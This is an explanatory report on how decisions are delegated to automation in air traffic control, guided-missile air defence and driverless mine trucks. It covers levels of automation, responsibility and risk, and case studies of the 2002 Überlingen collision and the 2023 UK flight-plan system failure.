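# Delegating decisions to machines in air traffic control, guided missiles and mine trucks: how responsibility and risk shift

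## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Air defence crews use radar and guided missiles to stop hostile aircraft and missiles. Open-pit mines move rock in haul trucks that can weigh several hundred tonnes when full. A wrong decision in any of these jobs can kill people, and the organisations that run them have handed some decisions to machines. Controllers have used warning software for decades, and some haul trucks have no driver. Most of these machines run conventional software, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Only a few use machine learning, where a program derives its rules from data.

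The decisions are mostly routine. A controller sees two airliners at the same height on paths that cross. On long-distance routes they must usually stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so the controller works out whether they will pass too close. If they will, the controller picks one to turn or climb and radios its pilot. In a missile battery, a new track (a moving radar contact with a speed, height and heading) appears on the screen. It has not answered identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. It may be an enemy missile or one of the crew's own jets with a faulty transponder, and the crew may have very little time to decide which. At the mine, a full truck and an empty one reach the same junction, and one has to give way. The drivers know the site's priority rule and can see each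 other.

### Functions and levels

Each of these decisions consists of smaller tasks, and a machine can take over some and leave the rest to people. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, allows for this by defining automation as a device or system that does, partly or fully, what a person used to do. By that definition, the electric starter in a car was automation when it replaced the hand crank, though hardly anyone would call it that now.

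Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the crossing airliners, radar already gathers their positions, and software can analyse them by projecting both tracks forward and flagging a conflict. A more automated system could recommend a turn, and one automated further could send the turn straight to the aircraft. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence missile system, has separate settings for different functions. The crew can leave identification to the computer or do it by hand, and can make engagement automatic or semi-automatic.

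Autonomy is a matter of degree. The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a ten-level scale, which the National Research Council reproduces. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only when its own rules call for it. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. An autonomous system, one that selects and carries out actions without a human command for each, sits somewhere in the upper part of this scale.

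The right level depends on the task. To use the council's examples, most people would happily leave a washing machine at level 7 or above, but not a baby-sitting robot.

The scale also combines two properties that can vary independently. Autonomy is how much a machine does after the operator's first input. Authority is the power to do things that the operator cannot override. The Airbus A320's flight computers keep the aircraft within set limits, which the pilots can exceed only by switching off some of the computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have "soft" limits that the crew can override. A driverless truck that anyone with an emergency stop button can halt has a lot of autonomy but not much authority.

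### Consent and exception

Most arguments about human oversight concern the step from level 5 to level 6. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, so the machine goes ahead even if the person fails to respond because of doubt, distraction or overload. Some versions of management by exception go a little further than level 6. In the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, for example, the machine has already begun to carry out its decision while the operator considers whether to override it.

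The idea is older than computers. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces it to management theory, particularly Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant has marked the unusually good and bad results. In the 1970s engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer as part of a wider scheme called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), following Sheridan, lists the supervisor's five jobs: planning, teaching the machine (in practice, entering instructions), monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result.

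Dekker and Woods use "anomaly" for trouble in the process itself, such as two aircraft on converging tracks, and "exception" for a judgement that whoever is handling the trouble is not handling it well. Software can detect converging tracks fairly easily, but it is much harder to compute whether the two crews have seen each other and are about to turn. A supervisor who steps in too soon takes back authority from people who may have been coping, but waiting for better evidence means taking over a worse situation. Dekker and Woods's main complaint about Sheridan's scale is that it gives no guidance on when to step in.

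*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, in which the machine acts only with the pilot's approval. The reason pilots gave most often was control. They leaned more towards management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the pilot intervenes, when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. Air defence doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the shortage of time favours management by exception while the task is highly critical, which favours consent.

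The table covers five systems from the three sectors. A conflict alert is ground software that warns a controller when two aircraft look likely to come too close. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is equipment on an aircraft that tells its pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch without help from whoever fired it. The driverless truck is part of an autonomous haulage system (AHS), which consists of the trucks, their positioning equipment, a radio network and control software.

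| System | Gathers and analyses | Chooses | Acts | The person's part | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | Machine | Controller | Controller and pilots | Gets a warning and works out the remedy | 1 for the choice |
| TCAS | Machine | Machine suggests one manoeuvre | Pilot, on most aircraft | Gets advice that the rules normally require pilots to follow | 4 |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Can veto (management by exception) | 6 |
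| Fire-and-forget missile | Person and machine before launch, machine after | Person picks the target, machine steers | Machine | Usually has no say after launch | 10 after launch |
| Driverless truck at a junction | Machine | Machine | Machine | Can stop the truck but approves no single move (a loose form of management by exception) | 7 |

The levels are approximate because the scale rates one choice at a time and each of these systems makes several. They can also mislead readers about how much choice a person has. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), reviewing aircraft collision avoidance, describe such systems as predicting collisions and recommending what to do, but a pilot with only seconds to respond and a standing instruction to comply is not weighing a recommendation in any ordinary sense. Level 6 likewise covers both a veto period of ten minutes and one of ten seconds. Patriot crews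 had ten seconds in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.

The psychologist John Hawley, who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, made the same distinction as the table. In a 2017 essay for the think tank CNAS, he described semi-automatic Patriot as only slightly more automated than the earlier Hawk missile system, with the operator still in the loop, and automatic mode as a significant jump.

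### Decisions made in advance

People do much of the deciding months or years before the machine acts, when they choose the rules, thresholds and maps it will apply.

Somebody has to decide how far ahead conflict alert software projects aircraft tracks and how close two tracks may come before the alarm sounds. A generous threshold produces alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely, while a tight one reduces false alarms but gives controllers less time. Dekker and Woods describe this as moving the decision criterion into a device. They expect a preset threshold to trigger the alarm typically too early or too late, because the right moment depends on circumstances the designer could not see.

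TCAS shows how obscure these earlier decisions can become. It gives its first alert roughly 45 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and if the threat persists it tells the pilot which way to go. Engineers developed the logic for choosing that instruction by hand over many years. Kochenderfer (2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that the logic contained many parameters tuned to varying extents and rules of thumb whose justification had been lost. The report proposed computing the logic from probabilistic models of how aircraft behave and an explicit penalty for each kind of bad outcome. People would still make decisions in advance, such as how bad a needless alert is compared with a collision, but a computer would work out the rules.

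For a missile battery, people decide in advance, among other things, which speeds, heights and headings mark a track as hostile, and how much a missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal should count. In a mine, a planner draws the roads and junctions on a digital map and sets the speed limits and priorities, so by the time two driverless trucks meet, the planner has largely settled which one yields.

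*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and that brittleness and opacity are design faults operators cannot repair. The group advocates certification before the military awards a contract, so it has reason to put the point strongly. Patriot's switchable modes are a partial counter-example, since a commander in the field can still move the system from exception back to consent. But the claim seems right about the classification rules, which no commander can rewrite during an engagement.

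When a decision is made also matters morally. The philosopher Patrick Lin, speaking at the forum behind the National Academies text, observed that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", and that law and ethics treat premeditated acts differently from reflexes. People forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in half a second, but an engineer who specified that swerve a year earlier has a weaker excuse. However, the engineer chose a rule for a whole class of situations and knew nothing about the particular one, so the decision was premeditated in a weaker sense than usual.

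### Hazard and risk

People who make such choices professionally use three terms strictly. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as two aircraft being closer than the minimum separation, or a truck and a pickup both having priority at the same junction. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety-critical system is one whose failure or incorrect behaviour could kill or injure people, and all five systems in the table qualify.

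The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply how often a dangerous event happens by the harm expected each time. Suppose that conflicting priorities arise at a junction ten times a year, and that one in a thousand of these conflicts ends in a death. The risk is 10 × 1/1,000, or 0.01 deaths a year, which is one death a century. A company that runs a hundred such junctions should expect about one death a year. In aviation, the probabilities are small but the consequences are far larger, because a single collision can kill hundreds.

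Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, describe how safety engineers conventionally apply these ideas. They define the system's boundary, identify ways it could behave dangerously, and classify the risk of each. Then they add safety functions, with more dependable ones where the risk is higher, and test the result against the safety requirements. The method works best when the system behaves predictably and engineers have anticipated the hazards. Automation tends to change which hazards exist as well as the size of the risks. For example, a driverless truck removes the risk of a driver falling asleep but introduces the risk that the truck keeps following an out-of-date map.

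### Who is responsible?

Suppose a road crew moves a junction at a mine on Monday, and the planner does not enter the change on the digital map. On Tuesday a driverless truck drives through the new junction without giving way and clips a pickup, breaking its driver's arm. Asking who is responsible means asking several different questions.

One kind of responsibility is causal. The old map, the road crew's work, the truck's failure to brake in time and the pickup's presence on the road were all causes of the collision. Causal responsibility carries no blame, and a truck or a map can have it as easily as a person.

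Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a job. The planner's duty was to keep the map current, and the site manager's was perhaps to make sure that road crews reported their changes. Porter and colleagues call this prospective responsibility. The planner had the duty before Monday and would have had it even if nobody had ever been hurt.

Moral blame concerns past actions and has further conditions. Porter and colleagues adopt the view that it is fair to hold people morally responsible only for what they had some control over, and only when they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because a person can be negligent in failing to find out. If the planner saw the notice about the junction and forgot it, the planner deserves some blame. If no notice arrived, the blame shifts towards the road crew, or towards whoever ran a mine where a road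 could be moved without the map-keeper finding out. It is also possible that someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone entitled to ask. The mine's manager may have to account for the collision to a safety inspector despite having had no part in the mistake and deserving no blame. Porter and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean backward-looking responsibility in general.

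Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. In criminal cases, a lack of moral fault tends to protect the defendant, but civil law can impose liability without fault. Depending on the country, the mining company may therefore owe the pickup's driver money even if everyone involved did their job properly.

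## Why do organisations hand decisions over?

Organisations usually justify automation by speed, cost or accuracy, and the balance differs between sectors. Navies automate air defence mainly because people can be too slow. Mining companies want trucks that work more hours, even though they may have to pay when a driverless truck injures someone. The US Federal Aviation Administration has too few air traffic controllers. All of them also hope for fewer mistakes.

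### Speed

The argument from speed is strongest for a warship facing a sea-skimming missile, which flies a few metres above the waves. Because the Earth curves, the ship's radar can't see the missile until it comes over the horizon. With both heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which this happens is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius and allows for air bending radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one at 900 m/s covers it in 31. Quadrupling the radar's height to 80 m extends the horizon only to 46 km, and the faster missile still arrives in 51 seconds.

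The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 900 m/s and must hit the missile at least 4.5 km away, because debris from a closer hit could still damage the ship. In a similar calculation in *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman allow the system ten seconds between detecting a missile and launching an interceptor. The table treats those ten seconds as machine time.

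| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 | 31 |
| Last 4.5 km, too close to intercept | −15 | −5 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 4.5 km | −5 | −5 |
| Detection, tracking and launch | −10 | −10 |
| Left for a person to identify the target and decide | 62 | 11 |

A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, according to *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001). A crew could therefore deal with the slower missile but not the faster one. A ship also typically needs to engage each missile three times, according to the same paper. An interceptor that works 80% of the time lets through one missile in five, while three in succession let through one in 125. If the first interceptor has to reach the missile at 9 km, to leave room for another attempt, the crew has 42 seconds for the slower missile and about one second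 for the faster.

These figures assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, but reflections from waves and land can delay detection. Prengaman and colleagues use a shorter horizon of ten nautical miles, which leaves 20 seconds before a supersonic missile hits. They helped to design the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which can fire without a human command, so they were hardly neutral, but the arithmetic holds regardless. The argument is weaker for slower targets, because a minute is enough time for a person to make a decision.

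People also lose time passing information to each other. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. According to a timeline by the naval history blog Station HYPO, about two minutes passed between the first launch and the impact. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. When the lookout later reported an incoming missile, nobody passed the report to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. The ship's automatic gun was on standby, so faster software would have made no difference unless the crew had switched the gun on.

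The ship's crew gains most from automatic fire, while the new risk falls on anyone nearby whom the system might mistake for a missile. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, written in 1993, Ousborne expected the US Navy to fight more often near coasts, among dense airline traffic and merchant shipping. Prengaman and colleagues accept that reacting quickly brings a chance of a false engagement, with little or no time for anyone to intervene. The designers therefore set an acceptable rate for each kind of mistake. A false first alert to the operators could happen once in 24 hours. A false automatic gun engagement had to be ten times rarer than a false recommendation to fire, and a false missile launch a hundred times rarer. The rate for recommendations is classified, so outsiders can't work out what rate of false missile launches the Navy accepted.

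The ship's officers approve firing rules in advance for each sector around the ship. In one sample rule, the gun may fire automatically at an unidentified radar track moving at 500 knots or more. Officers can also choose between "Normal" and "Sensitive" settings. The system fires on weaker evidence when set to "Sensitive", so an officer who selects it accepts more risk to other people in return for less risk to the ship.

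### Cost

Speed matters much less in a mine, where driverless trucks appeal mainly because they work more hours. Crewed machines stop for meals and shift changes, and these stops can take longer than scheduled. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, quote one mine operator whose drillers had an hour for lunch but could spend another hour travelling to the canteen and back. An automated drill keeps working during that time. Underground loaders whose buckets people fill by remote control carry less per load than crewed ones, but they move more rock overall because they keep working through shift changes and blasting.

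Most of the figures for haul trucks come from companies with an interest in the technology. The mining company Rio Tinto (2018) estimated that each of its autonomous trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia ran about 700 hours longer in 2017 than its conventional trucks, and that the unit cost of loading and hauling was around 15% lower. Mining Monthly reported that the company had claimed 1,000 extra hours for an earlier year. *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains*, published by iTnews, gives older company figures of 12% higher productivity and 13% lower costs.

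A comparison between two groups of trucks may partly reflect their age or the pits they work in. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, funded by the US government's occupational safety institute, provide a useful check. They concluded that the promised savings and productivity gains appear to be real, although some of the work they relied on came from the industry. They also found that some underground mines gave up on semi-automated loaders, and that the Northparkes mine in Australia succeeded only at the third attempt. One mine abandoned its project after the automated loaders stopped at tight turns in its spiral entry. Human drivers forced their loaders round these turns, sometimes hitting the walls.

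The technology has nonetheless spread quickly. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The count includes trucks that are ready to run without drivers but don't yet do so. China had 562 in 2024, according to earlier GlobalData figures in *Mining Technology*, so its fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years.

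The totals that vendors publish are good evidence that driverless mine trucks do ordinary production work on a large scale, but they give little information about cost or safety. In April 2026 Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck of the "ultra-class", the largest size, at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States. That model carries 290 tonnes. Komatsu says its customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes of material with the system since 2008, iVT International reported. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia, the equipment maker Epiroc has converted 78 trucks to driverless operation. The Construction Index reported in November 2026 that, by the companies' count, the Roy Hill system had moved more than 500 million tonnes. The first 100 million took more than three years, and the latest 100 million took five months.

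The other saving is labour. The OECD attributes a reduction of about 200 jobs to converting trucks at two of Rio Tinto's 16 Pilbara mines, and reports that 500 job cuts were expected more widely. By contrast, Haight (2023), in *Global perspectives on mining automation*, reported that nobody at the mines visited had involuntarily lost a job to automation. These findings can both be true, because the Australian mines on Haight's list were all coal mines, and a company can cut jobs by moving people or not replacing those who leave. One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for posts in its new autonomous system and transferred 80 of them.

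Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2022), in *Mining Automation*, go further and argue that automation requires more people to oversee and support the machines. They call this the automation paradox and trace it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work. Automation may require more skilled support workers, but the cuts at Rio Tinto make it doubtful that it increases total employment.

The mine's owners get most of the financial benefit, while controllers take on some of the strain. Each controller looks after an average of about 25 trucks. One controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick contrasted this with a crewed mine, where 40 drivers could each think for themselves. Several controllers had expected automation to make their work easier but found it harder. Some went up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody was free to replace them. Burnout leads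 people to leave, which increases the load on those who remain.

### The shortage of controllers

US air traffic control is short of controllers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of controllers had fallen by about 6% in a decade while traffic had risen by roughly 10%. Only about 2% of applicants complete the hiring and training process, according to Walsh, in *GAO*.

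The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed about 11,000 fully certified air traffic controllers in April 2026 and had another 4,000 in training. Its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563 certified controllers. The agency fills gaps with overtime, which rose from 1.7% in 2013 (costing $53 million) to 7.3% in 2025 (costing $259 million). The FAA concedes in the plan that this far exceeds any reasonable use of mandatory overtime and that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout. Hiring is improving, and *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026) puts the intake for the 2026 fiscal year at 2,235 trainees. But they need two to three years to qualify, and many drop out.

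Automation is partly a way for the FAA to get more work from its existing staff. Cooper (2026), in *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe*, reported that the agency credited new staffing models and scheduling tools for a cut of about 2,000 from its earlier target of 14,633 controllers. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, and the FAA calculates that better scheduling could raise this to five hours and so make up the shortfall. Yet the FAA admits in the same plan that it has no automated tools for optimising schedules and that local managers still do this by hand.

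Flying reported that the controllers' union had no say in the new target and disputes the model behind it. The union has an interest in higher staffing, but it is right to be wary of a target that depends on software the FAA has yet to install. If the software works less well than expected, controllers will work more overtime or passengers will face more delays. The FAA is still hiring about as many trainees as it can teach, which reduces this risk.

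Other planned tools would take over parts of the controller's job. Electronic flight strips replace the paper slips that record each flight, and a data link lets controllers send text instructions to pilots. The FAA also wants planning software, called SMART, to ease congestion before aircraft take off, but controllers would still keep the aircraft apart.

### Accuracy

Software applies the same rule at the same speed at any hour, whereas a driver reacts more slowly near the end of a night shift than at the start. This consistency also keeps equipment within its limits, which reduces wear.

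Automation can protect people even when it is no more accurate than they are, because it takes them out of dangerous places. At one mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, a rockfall had buried and destroyed an underground drill that was working automatically, with nobody beside it. The drill was no better than a person at predicting the fall, but the rock would probably have killed a driller standing there. This kind of safety mostly benefits the person who used to do the job, and does nothing for people who still work near the machine.

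Machines also make mistakes that people don't, or lead people into new ones. Control room staff at one underground mine use the expression "do a number 22" for loading a nonexistent wagon on a train of 21, a mistake that someone standing beside the train would be unlikely to make. At Northparkes, operators saw so many trivial fault messages that at least once someone failed to react to a critical one. Automated drills elsewhere can't cope with difficult ground, so people have to do the hardest drilling, even though they have lost some of their skill because the machine does the easy part. In air defence, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a Patriot battery that classified a British jet as a missile in 2003.

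Automation can reduce the total number of accidents and still introduce new kinds. Suppose that drivers at a mine cause 20 collisions a year. Driverless trucks reduce these to two but cause three of a new kind, because the digital map is sometimes wrong. The total falls to five, but three of those are of a kind the mine has never had to deal with, and its old precautions, such as rest breaks and driver training, will not prevent them.

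The errors may also happen together. Fifty drivers who each make one serious mistake a year will mostly make them on different days and in different places, but fifty trucks that share a map with one wrong junction can all make the same mistake there until someone corrects the map. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several parts or several copies of a system at once. An average taken over a year with few incidents may not include a failure of this kind.

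### Where the work and the risk go

In all three sectors, part of the operator's job passes to the people who set the rules and maps in advance, and part passes to others. Mine staff have to test software updates before installing them, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick were told that this takes considerable effort, partly because manufacturers explain so little about the changes. Excavator operators may also have a heavier workload because driverless trucks keep arriving to be filled, and a water cart driver reported rougher roads, apparently because the trucks follow exactly the same wheel tracks.

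This suggests that automation generally moves work and risk from the operator at the scene to designers, planners, maintainers and people nearby. The total risk can also fall. A mine that no longer has truck drivers has entirely removed the danger to them, and the danger to everyone else may be smaller than the danger the drivers faced.

The claim can be tested against accident records. If it is right, investigators should often trace accidents to thresholds, maps, software and procedures set long beforehand, and a growing share of the people hurt should be outside the machine. If most accidents still begin with a slip by the operator on duty, or if bystanders and maintenance crews have become safer along with the operators, the claim is wrong or matters much less.

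## What has been delegated in air traffic control, and how has it failed?

Air traffic control delegates most of its calculation to software, which processes flight plans, forecasts congestion and warns of conflicts, but controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart. The main exception is TCAS, the cockpit collision avoidance system, whose instructions pilots must normally follow even when a controller orders the opposite. Regulators settled which instruction takes priority only after a collision in 2002, in which one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

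### How the work is divided

Air traffic control starts with a flight plan, in which an airline states the aircraft's type, speed and route. A central computer system at Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, processes each plan and passes it to the countries on the route. Each country's software then works out which part of the route lies in that country's airspace and sends the details to its controllers. The British system handles about 800 plans an hour at busy times, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK Civil Aviation Authority commissioned. Staff type in only the few plans that the software rejects.

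Flow planners compare the expected traffic with the number of aircraft that controllers can safely handle. If they expect too many aircraft, they hold flights on the ground by giving them later departure slots. These slots don't affect aircraft already in the air, and the European slots don't cover flights from other continents.

Once an aircraft is flying, a controller keeps it apart from others. Software supplies the positions, but the controller chooses the remedy.

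Two further layers are meant to catch mistakes, first the conflict alert on the ground and then, if that fails, TCAS in the cockpit. TCAS uses no ground equipment, so it should keep working when everything on the ground has gone wrong.

### How two TCAS units coordinate

A TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's height. From the changes in these figures, the unit estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before that point and tells the pilots to climb or descend about 35 seconds before it, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German federal investigators' report on the 2002 collision. At 35 seconds, two airliners flying straight at each other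 at 480 knots each would be about nine nautical miles apart.

The two crews need opposite instructions. Suppose that the unit on aircraft A reaches the threshold a moment before the unit on aircraft B.

1. A's unit predicts how far apart the aircraft would pass if A climbed and if A descended, and chooses the larger gap. Say that this means climbing.
2. It sends B's unit a coded message, through the transponders, that rules out passing above A.
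3. B's unit therefore chooses a descent and sends A's unit the matching message.
4. If both units happen to choose the same direction at the same moment, the one whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

The first instruction typically calls for climbing or descending at about 1,500 feet a minute. If both pilots comply for half a minute, the gap between them grows by 1,500 feet. If one complies and the other stays level, it grows by 750 feet. If the other flies the wrong way at the same rate, the gap doesn't grow, because both aircraft climb or descend together.

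### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening a Russian Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over Germany, near Lake Constance, and the control centre in Zurich was responsible for them. Each had a working TCAS unit.

Zurich had two controllers on the night shift. One of them went to rest about 20 minutes before the collision. The BFU found that managers had tolerated this practice for years. The other controller had to do the jobs of radar controller, planner and supervisor, with an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. When the first one left, neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guiding into Friedrichshafen. The remaining controller had to handle the Airbus from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency.

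Technicians were also doing planned work on the centre's computers, which weakened several protections at once. The radar was in a fallback mode that did not show controllers the visual conflict warning, and the main telephone system was off. The backup telephone line had a fault, so the controller struggled to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, and neighbouring centres could not reach Zurich.

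The table shows the last two minutes.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | | | Conflict alert sounds in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre |
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Zurich orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew comply | TCAS: "climb"; the crew have just started down | |
| 32 | | | Audible conflict alert in Zurich, which nobody hears |
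| 29 | | Crew acknowledge the order | Zurich repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 13 | Crew report a TCAS descent | | The controller does not hear the report |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Karlsruhe controllers tried eleven times to phone Zurich but couldn't reach the responsible controller. In theory they could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with him first.

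In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the TCAS instruction, the pilot at the controls pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller repeated the order to descend, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

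The controller did not know that he was contradicting TCAS. The two aircraft's TCAS units coordinated but sent nothing to his screen, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report. If he had happened to tell the Boeing to descend, his order would have matched the one from TCAS. TCAS can reverse an instruction when the other aircraft isn't following its own, but neither unit did, and engineers improved the reversal logic in a later version.

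All 71 people died. According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. The BFU also blamed the staffing at Zurich and the incomplete, partly contradictory rules on TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

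In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller orders the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report that the conflict is over. The TCAS instruction therefore takes priority over the controller's for about half a minute. That seems right, because TCAS gives the two crews matching instructions, and a controller's order could undo that coordination. The drawback is that pilots sometimes manoeuvre unnecessarily, for example when another aircraft climbs fast towards a level 1,000 feet below them but would have stopped there anyway.

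### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

The British failure hurt nobody, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. It began with a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that complied with international rules.

A flight plan describes the route partly as a list of waypoints, each with a short code. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. This plan included DVL, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol's system then added waypoints to the plan, as it normally does, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.

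According to the CAA review, software at NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol's system had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville. Its code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, so the software accepted it, but took its position in the route from the entry for Devil's Lake. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software could not resolve this, so it shut itself down rather than risk sending corrupt data to controllers.

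The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

This was a common-cause failure. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same hardware. Backups are valuable mainly when their failures are independent. Suppose that each of two computers fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects both computers. The chance that both fail on a given day becomes

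(0.1 × 1/1,000) + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

which is about a hundred times higher. A third identical computer would barely help, because the shared fault would disable it too. With a software fault like the one at NATS, the backup had no chance at all, since the same program given the same input does the same thing.

One remedy is to have a different team write the backup's software. NATS does this for its radar and radio systems but considered it too expensive for flight plans, and knew of no other country's service that did it. A cheaper remedy would have been to keep a plan that had just stopped the primary from reaching the backup, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with hindsight that the design should have done this. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. That is a reasonable defence of the primary's shutdown but a weaker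 one of the backup's, because the backup could have set one plan aside and stopped only if another also failed.

NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes. The programmers missed part of the logic, and neither company's tests revealed the omission. The system then processed more than 15 million plans without encountering the combination that eventually stopped it, so its good record was weak evidence that this fault was absent.

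### The cost of stopping safely

The shutdown protected people in the air. Controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data, and NATS reported no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, and they had to spend most of that effort updating flights already in the air. Between 11:00 and 13:00, the limit for all UK airspace fell from 360 departures an hour to 30. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

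The repair took longer than necessary. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, so the system received it and shut down again every time engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

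About 300,000 people had their flights cancelled and another 95,000 waited more than three hours, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. The CAA review put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million, most of it borne by airlines. NATS estimated that hiring about 200 more people to enter plans by hand would provide 80% of the software's capacity for £10.75 million a year. Even if these staff could prevent the entire loss, hiring them would pay for itself only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years or so. The reviewers accepted that full manual cover was not worth the money, partly because NATS expected so much typing to cause dangerous errors. They did recommend better engineering cover at busy times, which seems better value.

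### Washington, 29 January 2025

An Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided at night as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The ground alert sounded, and the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed. The US accident investigators' report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026), explains why neither prevented the collision.

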